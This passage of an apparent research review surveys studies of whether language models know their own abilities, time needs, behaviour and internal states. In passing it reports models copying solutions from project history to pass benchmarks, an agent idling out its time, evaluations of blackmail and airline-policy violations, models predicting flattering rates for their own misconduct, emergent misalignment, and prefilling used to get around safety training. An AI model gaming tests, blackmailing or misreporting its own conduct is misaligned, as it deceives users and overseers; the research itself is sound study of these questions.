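Leaving out the broken tasks reduces GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence from 38 points to 23, Gemini 3 Pro's from 55 to 46 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 34 to 22. In the last column, overconfidence nearly disappears for two of the models, but this isn't realistic because the agents would have had to solve every broken task while solving no more than half of the sound ones.

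Even the more moderate correction may be too large, because agents can pass some broken tasks. NeuronFeed, a news site, gives a pass rate of 80.3% for recent frontier models on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed some of these without solving them, since The Decoder reports that some models copied solutions from a project's history. NeuronFeed also says that human reviewers found tests that checked too little in 9.4% of tasks. Such tests could pass faulty code and so hide overconfidence. Broken tasks therefore probably explain some of the measured overconfidence, but less than half of it.

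Broken tests would also make agents look slightly worse at telling their correct solutions from their incorrect ones. If 15 of GPT-5.2-Codex's 65 recorded failures were actually correct, and it was about as confident in them as in its other correct solutions, the AUROC of its confidence estimates after the work would rise only from 0.58 to about 0.60.

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes as increasingly contaminated. This usually means that models have seen the problems or their solutions in training. Contamination would tend to raise the models' success rate, so it is unlikely to have caused the overconfidence.

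Measured overconfidence depends as much on how hard the tasks are as on whether the tests are fair. A model that estimates a 75% chance of success on every task is overconfident by 50 percentage points on a benchmark where it passes 25% of tasks. According to NeuronFeed, frontier models' pass rates on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models that kept estimating 75% over that period would have gone from overconfident to slightly underconfident without any improvement in self-knowledge.

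Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents to score their own work after trying to rebuild programs from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its own. Claude Opus 5 was an exception to the general pattern and usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. This may be because it scored 96.8% on these tasks, which left it little room to overrate itself. When it did badly, it could still be far too optimistic. On one program, Opus 5 and Sol both gave themselves about 70%, but their real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

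### Confidence shown by choices

The confidence percentage a model states may not reflect the information it uses to act. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore inferred confidence from models' choices, much as Hampton did with his monkeys. In the "Delegate Game", a model first sees how a teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, trying to get the team as many correct answers as possible.

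Suppose the model and its teammate each get half the questions right. If the model delegates at random, the team scores 50%. If it keeps exactly the questions it can answer and the teammate gets half of the others right, the team scores 75%.

Ackerman tested 17 models on scientific and factual questions that they had already answered once. Many tended to delegate the questions they had got wrong and answer the rest themselves. But a model could do this without knowing what it knows, by delegating long or technical questions because they look hard. Ackerman controlled for such cues, including the topic, the length of the question and, for some models, the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the correlation between a model's earlier success and its decision was never more than 0.3.

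For models that provide the probability of each possible answer, Ackerman could also check whether they delegated more when the probability had been spread across several answers. The correlation was nearly 0.5 for the best model. This is probably a fairer test of whether a model uses its own uncertainty, because a model can be certain and wrong.

Newer models generally did better, but all the models relied heavily on how hard a question looked, which sometimes misled them. Several delegated more when the answer was a number, even though they were better than average at those questions. Some OpenAI models were reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Many models had the relevant information, but only Claude Sonnet 3.5 used it well enough to raise the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on scientific questions and 8.6 on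 factual ones.

In the "Second Chance Game", Ackerman told models that their earlier answer was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model had to work out what it would normally say and avoid it. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman compared this with telling them only that the earlier answer had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but even the best changed them only about half as often as they should have.

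Models could also produce this result by picking an implausible answer or by answering more randomly. Ackerman ruled out these alternatives on both sets of questions for only three models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. Other models did best at delegating, so knowing whether one can answer and knowing what one would answer seem to be separate abilities. Ackerman also acknowledges that models may have learned facts about their own knowledge in training and could therefore succeed without examining their current state.

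### Does a model know more than an onlooker?

Ackerman's controls cover only the cues that a researcher thinks to include. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) instead trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. They then trained other probes to predict whether the first model would be correct from the activations of a different model reading the same question. If a model has privileged information about whether it will be right, the probes that read its own activations should be more accurate.

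On the full sets of questions, the models were usually no better at predicting their own correctness than another model was. But pairs of the three main models, all fairly small, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. One model can therefore predict many of another's mistakes by judging which questions it would get wrong itself, which makes it seem better informed about the other model than it is. Testing whether a model has extra information about itself requires looking at questions that only one of the two gets right.

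On those questions, probes that read the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual knowledge and none for mathematics. This may be because a model's ability to recall a singer's birthplace depends on what it retained from training, whereas anyone who reads an equation can judge its difficulty. Ashuach and colleagues found that the factual advantage grew in the later layers, which they think fits a memory search.

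The result suggests that models have a little privileged information about their factual knowledge. It doesn't show that they can report or use this information, because researchers extracted it from the activations with a probe. It also doesn't explain the overconfidence in the programming studies, which mostly concerned whether an agent could complete a task.

### How long will it take?

An agent that can do a task may still need to know whether it can finish in time. For example, someone whose train leaves in forty minutes has to judge whether she has time to cook dinner first.

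Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's were 3.6 times. Garikaparthi's reported range of four to seven times too long describes only these two larger models. The two small open models typically underestimated, at 0.78 times the actual time for Qwen3-8B and 0.55 times for OLMo3-7B, and their estimates had no detectable relationship with the actual times.

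These errors occur partly because a language model has no internal clock and can't detect how fast it is running. In Garikaparthi's example, a 200-token piece of code might take 4 seconds on a powerful chip and 20 on an ordinary one, so a model could predict its output exactly and still misjudge the time.

A model might still know which of two tasks would take longer. Models nearly always got this right for random pairs, but they could do so with simple rules, such as that coding takes longer than summarizing. Garikaparthi therefore chose 26 pairs that were harder to judge. In 11 of them, the task labelled as harder was quicker, and GPT-5 got only 2 of the 11 right. It may have been judging by how hard the tasks sounded, but the evidence is thin. The other three models got about half of these pairs right. A model that was guessing would do as badly as GPT-5 only about 3% of the time, but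 with four models there is about one chance in eight that at least one would do so by luck.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer agents on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, from exam questions to research projects that could take many hours. Their main experiments compared Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent first forecast how long it would need for a task, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

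| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too long | Typical error, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |

These errors are the opposite of the planning fallacy in people. But the agents did distinguish long tasks from short ones. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the equation

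log(forecast) = α + β × log(actual time).

Forecasts don't depend on the task's actual duration if β is 0, and rise in proportion to it if β is 1. The estimates of β were 0.89 for both Fable 5.1 and Sol, and 1.12 for Astra. Sol's forecasts were on average about three times the actual duration for both short and long tasks, so a user could improve them by dividing by three.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted about an hour and a half for most of the programs they had to rebuild, and β was only about 0.2 for both. Opus 4.8's average forecast was much closer only because its runs happened to take about as long as its usual guess. It predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Older agents had shown less sensitivity in a preliminary study, but that study covered only one kind of task, so it doesn't prove that newer agents have improved.

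### Whose time are they estimating?

Models learn from a lot of text about how long people take to do things, so they might give human times when asked about themselves. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this in another preliminary study by asking Fable 5 and Sol how long each task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional".

Fable 5 estimated that a human would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol estimated about three times as long. These gaps were much larger than the roughly 10% difference made by changing "complete" to "finish" in the question, so the models were not just repeating human times. For one huge project, rebuilding the program LuaJIT, Fable 5 estimated 8 hours for itself and 4,000 for a human.

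However, neither model predicted that it would be faster than a human on short tasks, while both predicted that they would be about ten times faster on long ones. Human times may therefore still influence their forecasts for short tasks. This would fit Garikaparthi's finding that GPT-5 and GPT-4o predicted human-scale times for work that took them seconds.

The question about "a frontier AI agent" is a generic-subject control. Both models predicted only slightly less time for themselves than for AI agents in general, so their forecasts may mostly reflect what they have learned about such agents. Actual times can differ much more between agents. In the preliminary study with older models, Opus 4.8 took almost five times as long as GPT-5.5 on average to rebuild programs, so a generic forecast could hardly be right for both.

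### Keeping to time and looking back

A user may also tell an agent how long to work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave each agent three different durations for every task, and the longest was usually 16 times the shortest. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 5.1 less than twice. Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. When the researchers ran Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's harness and Astra in Anthropic's, most of the difference remained, so the difference came mainly from the models.

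Astra was much better at keeping to a set time than at forecasting how long a task would take. Its runs typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18, while its forecasts missed by a factor of 2.9. The agents could check a clock as they worked, which helps explain the difference, but this only works if the agent remembers to check. In one run, Fable 5.1 had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question, thought for ten minutes before checking the time, and answered after fifteen minutes.

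An agent can finish on time without using the time well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko classified the transcripts of 158 Astra runs and found that in 14 the agent had apparently finished and then put itself to sleep until the time was up. In another 74 it re-checked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. For all three agents, the longest duration led to a better score than the shortest on only about a quarter of tasks.

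Agents were much better at estimating how long a task had taken, provided they could see records of the time. On 23 finished tasks, Sol's estimates were typically off by 7% when the transcript still contained timestamps and similar clues. When the researchers removed these clues, Sol was typically off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable 5.1 and Astra by a factor of about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions.

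The agents therefore learned how much time had passed largely from written records, which an onlooker could also read. Simply counting the events in the transcript worked about as well as asking the agents. In a preliminary study of 200 runs in each company's harness, the event count correlated with the actual time at 0.91 in Anthropic's harness and 0.52 in OpenAI's, compared with 0.86 and 0.48 for the agents' own estimates.

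## Can language models predict their own behaviour?

Language models can be trained to predict some features of their own short answers better than other models can. But when they predict how they would behave across many situations, such as how often they would lie under pressure, their answers mostly describe AI assistants in general.

Developers want to use a model's predictions of its own behaviour because they can't test it in every situation it will meet. An airline that wants to know whether its AI agent would break the refund rules for an angry customer can stage hundreds of conversations, or it can ask the agent. Asking takes much less work, but it only helps if the answer reflects how that particular agent would behave.

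### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models about one property of the answer they would give to a prompt. For example, a model that would answer "Togo" when asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji should say "o" when asked for the second character of its response. The researchers also asked whether a model would give an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked about a property because a model could produce the answer itself just by ignoring the words "Suppose you were asked the following". They didn't let models write out any reasoning first.

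Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task not in those examples. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The model may have improved by learning facts from the examples that any other model could also learn, so the improvement doesn't show introspection. To test for this, Binder and colleagues trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then compared how well the two models predicted that behaviour.

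| Whose behaviour | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

Each model was better at predicting itself, so a difference in overall capability can't explain the gap. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The weakest model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

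The trained models could also estimate, with some accuracy, how likely their answers were. If a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should estimate a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". On one such task, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after it was trained on its own behaviour, while the model trained on Llama's behaviour only got down to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so they can't have taught Llama these probabilities directly.

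In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no examples of predicting its own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorized facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

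Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off its second letter. This is speculation, but it fits the models' failures. They could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, which would require working out much of the story first. An earlier version of the paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), reports that models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. The training also did not clearly help on a broader test of what models know about themselves and their circumstances.

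### Naming a habit

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to behave in a particular way could describe that behaviour, even though nobody had described it to them. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiments with smaller open models. One model learned from examples to prefer a chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. Another learned to write insecure code, and a third learned to play a game in which it had to get the user to say a particular word, such as "ring", without saying it first.

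The researchers then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" or had the model pick from a list the word it wanted the user to say. The model's answers matched its habit 100% of the time for risk, 82% to 85% for insecure code, and 56% to 72% for the word game, depending on the word and how the researchers had trained it.

Training made this model an exception among AI assistants, and its answers reflect that. A model with only a general theory of AI assistants would presumably say that it writes secure code. It is less clear that the model has privileged access, because an onlooker who read the training examples could also work out that it would take risks. Lindsey thinks the result does require privileged access, and the training examples aren't in the model's context when it answers. But Binder and colleagues wouldn't count it as introspection, because they reserve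 the word for knowledge of facts that don't follow from the training data.

The model might also describe its habit without using any information about itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest that insecure code and admissions of writing dangerous code may already be associated in the pretraining text. Training a model on insecure code could then also make it more likely to say that it writes dangerous code.

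Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the effect by adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations. A list that worked for risk produced the right answers about insecure code only around a fifth of the time, so it wasn't switching on a general ability of the model to describe itself. Lindsey takes a similar result by Atticus Wang and colleagues as a sign that models know their habits partly by introspection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) says only that the mechanisms may be related. The fixed list might make the model both choose risky options and describe itself as risky, without the model basing its description on how it chooses.

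An experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues is harder to explain by association. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using randomly generated weights, much as someone choosing a flat might count rent twice as heavily as size. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have learned them from ordinary text.

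In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models notice when they have become harmful. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then trained the models again on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 model versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness had a correlation of 0.79 with their measured harmfulness.

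The models were less reliable at reporting how far they had recovered. On scales from 0 to 1, the trivia models' measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 after the second round of training, but their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten responses. Still, the smaller models in particular went on behaving harmfully after they had started to describe themselves as harmless. There is also a simpler explanation for the high self-ratings before the second round. A model that has learned to say vile things might call itself evil for the same reason that it insults the user.

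### Would a near-twin do as well?

Song and colleagues argue that, even without introspection, a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model can. A woman can often guess what her twin will order in a restaurant by asking herself what she would like, and she would do better than a stranger only because the twins are alike. A model is more like itself than like any other model, so a fair test of introspection compares its predictions with those of a nearly identical model.

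They tested this on grammar with 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Each item was a pair of sentences, S₁ and S₂, one grammatical and one not. A model's own preference is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence. The researchers compared this preference with the model's answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If models can introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-twin.

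The models mostly chose the right sentence by either method, so they understood the questions. But on the 294 pairs where the models differed, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones did, and a model had no advantage in predicting itself beyond what this similarity explained. Song and colleagues found the same when they asked which of two words better continued a text, even for nonsense sentences, which have no correct answer that could lead all the models to the same choice.

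It is debatable whether these questions called for introspection, since they were about English rather than the model. Someone can know that "whom" is correct in a sentence and still say "who", and their answer to a grammar question isn't a failed prediction of what they would say. The experiment shows that models don't use their own probabilities to judge grammar, but they might predict their own behaviour better if asked directly what they would write. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger, closed models might give a different result.

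Their objection weakens Binder and colleagues' main comparison, since GPT-4o and Llama are very different models. It is especially relevant if models predict themselves by simulation, because a nearly identical model could run almost the same simulation. The test with changed behaviour helps answer the objection, as GPT-4o's predictions changed with its behaviour, but a nearly identical model given the same training might also have predicted the new behaviour.

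Other comparisons between a model and an outsider have also had mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour better than outside models' explanations did, even when the outside models were stronger. But the outside models came from different model families, so similarity could again explain the gap. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than other models trained on the same data.

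### Predicting conduct

Blandfort and Pawar tested forecasts that a developer might want. Their nine evaluations measure, among other things, how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, how differently it treats loan or job applicants from different demographic groups, and how often it resorts to blackmail when someone threatens its goals. In one evaluation, the model plays an airline agent whose customers keep demanding things the airline's policy forbids. The booking software doesn't enforce the policy, so only the model's own conduct prevents a violation.

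The researchers tested six small or medium-sized models. They also tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning, which made twelve configurations in total. They measured how often each configuration showed the behaviour under a range of conditions, such as different academic subjects or kinds of customer request, and asked it to predict those rates.

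The score was the correlation between predicted and actual rates. It measures whether a model predicts higher rates in conditions where the behaviour is more common, so a model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0. The researchers left out cases where a model's behaviour hardly varied or was too noisy to predict.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
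|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The generic-subject control (middle column of scores) did at least as well in both rows. With the exact questions, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 was within the margin of error. The higher score in the last column may partly reflect averaging, which removes some of the noise in individual answers. But individual models showed the same pattern. Their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

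Models given records of their own behaviour made no special use of them. Blandfort and Pawar showed six smaller models their measured rates on some conditions and asked them to predict the rest. The average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted the same models' rates from the same records. Claude might simply be better at reading data, so the researchers also had each smaller model predict the behaviour of all six from their records. The models predicted their own behaviour no better than that of the others (correlations of 0.24 and 0.25, respectively).

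A model asked about AI agents in general might imagine what it would do itself and report that, so its general answer would also draw on self-knowledge. Most of the prompts described the situation using "you", which could encourage this. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the instructions so that nothing before the final question mentioned "you". With the exact test questions, the correlations were 0.37 when the model was asked about itself and 0.38 when it was asked about AI agents in general.

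They also looked at cases where a model gave different answers about itself and about AI agents in general. The difference between the two answers didn't track how the model departed from the average of the other models, though it should have if the model's answer about itself contained self-knowledge.

### A flattering first person

Models predicted better behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves when given only a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact questions. On academic questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted slightly higher rates for themselves. Epley and Dunning's students showed the same bias when they expected to be more generous than their peers.

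The models often denied bad behaviour. In a check on the wording, when the smaller models had only a description, 72% of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI agents in general. They may have understood the two questions differently. A driver asked whether he would text at the wheel will probably say no, but if asked how many drivers in a hundred do it, he will give a number. His first answer reflects his principles, and he may be sincere.

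A more flattering prediction can also be more accurate. In a test of whether models would choose a wrong answer because it earned more points, their predictions from a description were on average only 2 points too low for themselves, but 31 points too high for AI agents in general. But in the test of misuse under pressure, they underestimated their own rate by 42 points. A developer therefore shouldn't be reassured when a model says "I would not do that", and can't correct its forecasts by adding a fixed amount to each one.

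The study found no evidence that the frontier models were better at this than the smaller ones. On the four evaluations where the two could be compared, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Where the frontier models did do better, they were also better at predicting other models, which suggests that they had a better understanding of AI assistants in general.

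### Training changes what the model has to predict

Blandfort and Pawar also trained each of four models on records of its own behaviour. Each model had to learn how much more often it endorsed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". This tendency differs between models much more than the overall rate of agreement does, so a model can't predict it well from information about other models.

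All four models got better at predicting the tendency on new kinds of question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's correlation, for example, rose from −0.17 to about 0.7. But the training also changed the tendency, by 0.27 on average for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.05 for Gemma-4-31B. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama partly describes how it behaved before the training.

The improvement didn't carry over reliably to other behaviour. Self-reports about demographic bias improved, but partly because the training made the models more alike and so easier to predict from one another. For Gemma, the correlation for self-reports rose by 0.41, while the correlation for predictions based only on other models' behaviour rose by 0.12. The remaining 0.29 may be a real gain in self-knowledge, but the other models gained less, and none of them improved consistently across the evaluations.

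### Why the results can coexist

Binder and colleagues trained models to predict one short answer at a time. Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked models without this training how often they would do something. To find out whether these are the same ability, Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on 30,000 examples, using a method based on Binder and colleagues', and tested them on both kinds of prediction.

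| Model | Accuracy on single answers, before and after | Correlation for rates of behaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46% → 74% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34% → 70% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% → 65% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% → 71% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The training taught the models to predict single answers but hardly helped them forecast their rates of behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tentatively suggest that when a model reads a prompt, its activations contain information about the answer it is about to give, so training only has to teach it to report that information. A rate over hundreds of situations wouldn't be in the activations for any one prompt, so to estimate it the model would have to simulate many situations and count the results. They propose testing this by training a probe to predict a model's rates from its activations.

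Betley and colleagues' result is also compatible with models failing to forecast rates. Their models had one strong habit that applied almost everywhere, and were only asked to describe it. Blandfort and Pawar scored models on predicting where a behaviour would be more or less common. A model might manage the first task but not the second, just as a woman may know she is impatient without being able to say which of next week's meetings will make her lose her temper.

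The results also depend on how much there was to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a behaviour that is specific to one model as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. On academic questions the share is close to zero, so models had almost no chance to show self-knowledge there.

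In the airline test, the share is close to one, yet models predicted their own violations poorly (a correlation of 0.11 with the exact material). They may have failed because they saw only the start of each conversation, and long conversations are hard to foresee. Each correlation also rests on just seven conditions. The demographic bias test, where the share is 0.76, is stronger evidence because models saw everything they would be deciding on. Their predictions reached a correlation of 0.26 whether they were asked about themselves or about AI agents in general.

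Models' predictions may contain some information that can't be found in other models' behaviour. After controlling for how other models behaved, predictions made from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour, mostly because of the results for demographic bias and giving in to pushback. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, or it could come from reading the questions carefully, which would help predict any model's behaviour.

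For most of the evaluations, a developer could have predicted a model's behaviour better from other models' behaviour than from the model's predictions about itself. The other models' average measured behaviour had a correlation of 0.53 with the model's own, more than twice the correlation for its best self-predictions. This method doesn't work where models differ most. In the airline test the correlation was −0.09, so the airline would still have to stage the conversations.

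## Can language models detect their own internal states?

Some language models can sometimes detect that researchers have altered their activations, even when nothing in the text reveals the change. But they are unreliable at this, and when they notice a change they often can't say what it was. Their explanations of how they reached an answer can also be quite wrong.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models adds two numbers. The model used two routes in parallel, one to estimate the answer and the other to work out its last digit. For 36 + 59, combining an estimate of about 92 with a last digit of 5 gives 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. It had probably learned to add by practising on sums in its training text, and to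 explain addition from people's explanations.

Another 2025 study from Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints to some questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular option. If a model chose C without a hint but A when the hint favoured A, the hint had probably caused the change. In these cases the models usually argued for A without mentioning the hint, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings. Unlike the shoppers, the models may have left out something they could have reported, since the hint was in their context.

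Both studies concern how a model reached an answer. They leave open whether a model can report its current state. To test that, researchers need to know what the state is, so Lindsey created it himself.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's method, concept injection, begins with finding the activation pattern for a concept such as bread. He gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted its average activations for the same prompt with other words. The remainder, v, is what is particular to bread. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during a different conversation. If h is the residual stream at one layer and α is the strength of the injection, the new state is

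h′ = h + αv.

In this conversation, the researcher told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection started just before the question and continued throughout the reply.

The order of the reply matters because injecting the pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write about bread. A model that wrote "bread" and then claimed to have detected a thought about bread might only have read its own words. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified it correctly. For example, when he injected a pattern taken from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting.

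Lindsey tested nine released Claude models. The two newest, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials when he injected the pattern at the best strength about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%.

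An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and it didn't say yes more often. A model injected with the concept of bread might also claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it talk about bread. Lindsey therefore told Opus 4.1 to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

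The model did much worse when it wasn't told what to look for. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. Models also added details that the experiment could not check, such as claims that a thought was "overly intense" or had caused an emotion. Lindsey stresses that models usually fail these tests and that they never encounter injected concepts in ordinary use.

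### Accepting a word as one's own

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to something a model might need to do in practice. Users can sometimes write the start of a model's reply, which is called prefilling, and some do this to get around its safety training. It would therefore help if a model could distinguish the words it generated from those a user wrote.

Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled the reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. He then repeated the conversation with the pattern for bread injected into the model's activations before the prefilled word. This made the model more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind, much as Johansson's participants explained choices they hadn't made.

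The text was identical in both conversations, so the model can't have judged only by whether "bread" suited the sentence. It must also have used its earlier activations, which normally contain information about what it will say next. When Lindsey injected the pattern only after the prefilled word, the effect disappeared.

The injection worked best just over halfway through the network. Injecting at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts had no such effect here, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

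### Noticing a change without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models can detect an injection without access to its content. They repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent replies, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but identified at most 14% of the concepts. Llama detected up to 32% and identified up to 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one.

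When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the models had some access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. But the model that graded the replies was told to count related guesses as correct, which weakens this argument. A guess of "weather" for "lightning", for example, would not have been counted as wrong.

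Their other experiments provide better evidence. In one, they stopped the injection just before Qwen replied. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. In another, Qwen's wrong guesses at the concept came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The model seems to first notice that something is unusual and then either guess or, as the injection continues, drift towards the right word.

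Lederman and Mahowald also tested whether the model tended to say yes to questions about injected thoughts in general. They injected a concept into the model while asking it whether someone had injected a thought into a different model, about which it had no evidence. At many layers, it said yes as often as when they asked about itself, so its self-reports at those layers are not good evidence of introspection.

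At other layers, Qwen said yes much more often about itself. With a strong injection at those layers, it also claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its detection rate at the same layers, so the tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the gap between the two kinds of question as evidence that models have direct access to their own states, but they later withdrew this interpretation. The question about another model had used a longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, its detection rate in the early layers was also low. When both questions used a short prompt, the gap shrank but often remained.

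### An injected thought or a strange prompt?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Lindsey's trials were either normal or altered by an injection, so a model could do well just by noticing that something was odd. They added trials in which they changed the prompt instead of the activations, telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

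Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, making few false reports in normal trials and a fair number of correct ones after injections. But they also reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. Singh and colleagues then asked the models whether each trial involved an injection, a manipulated prompt or neither. Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "neither". Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed the three-option test.

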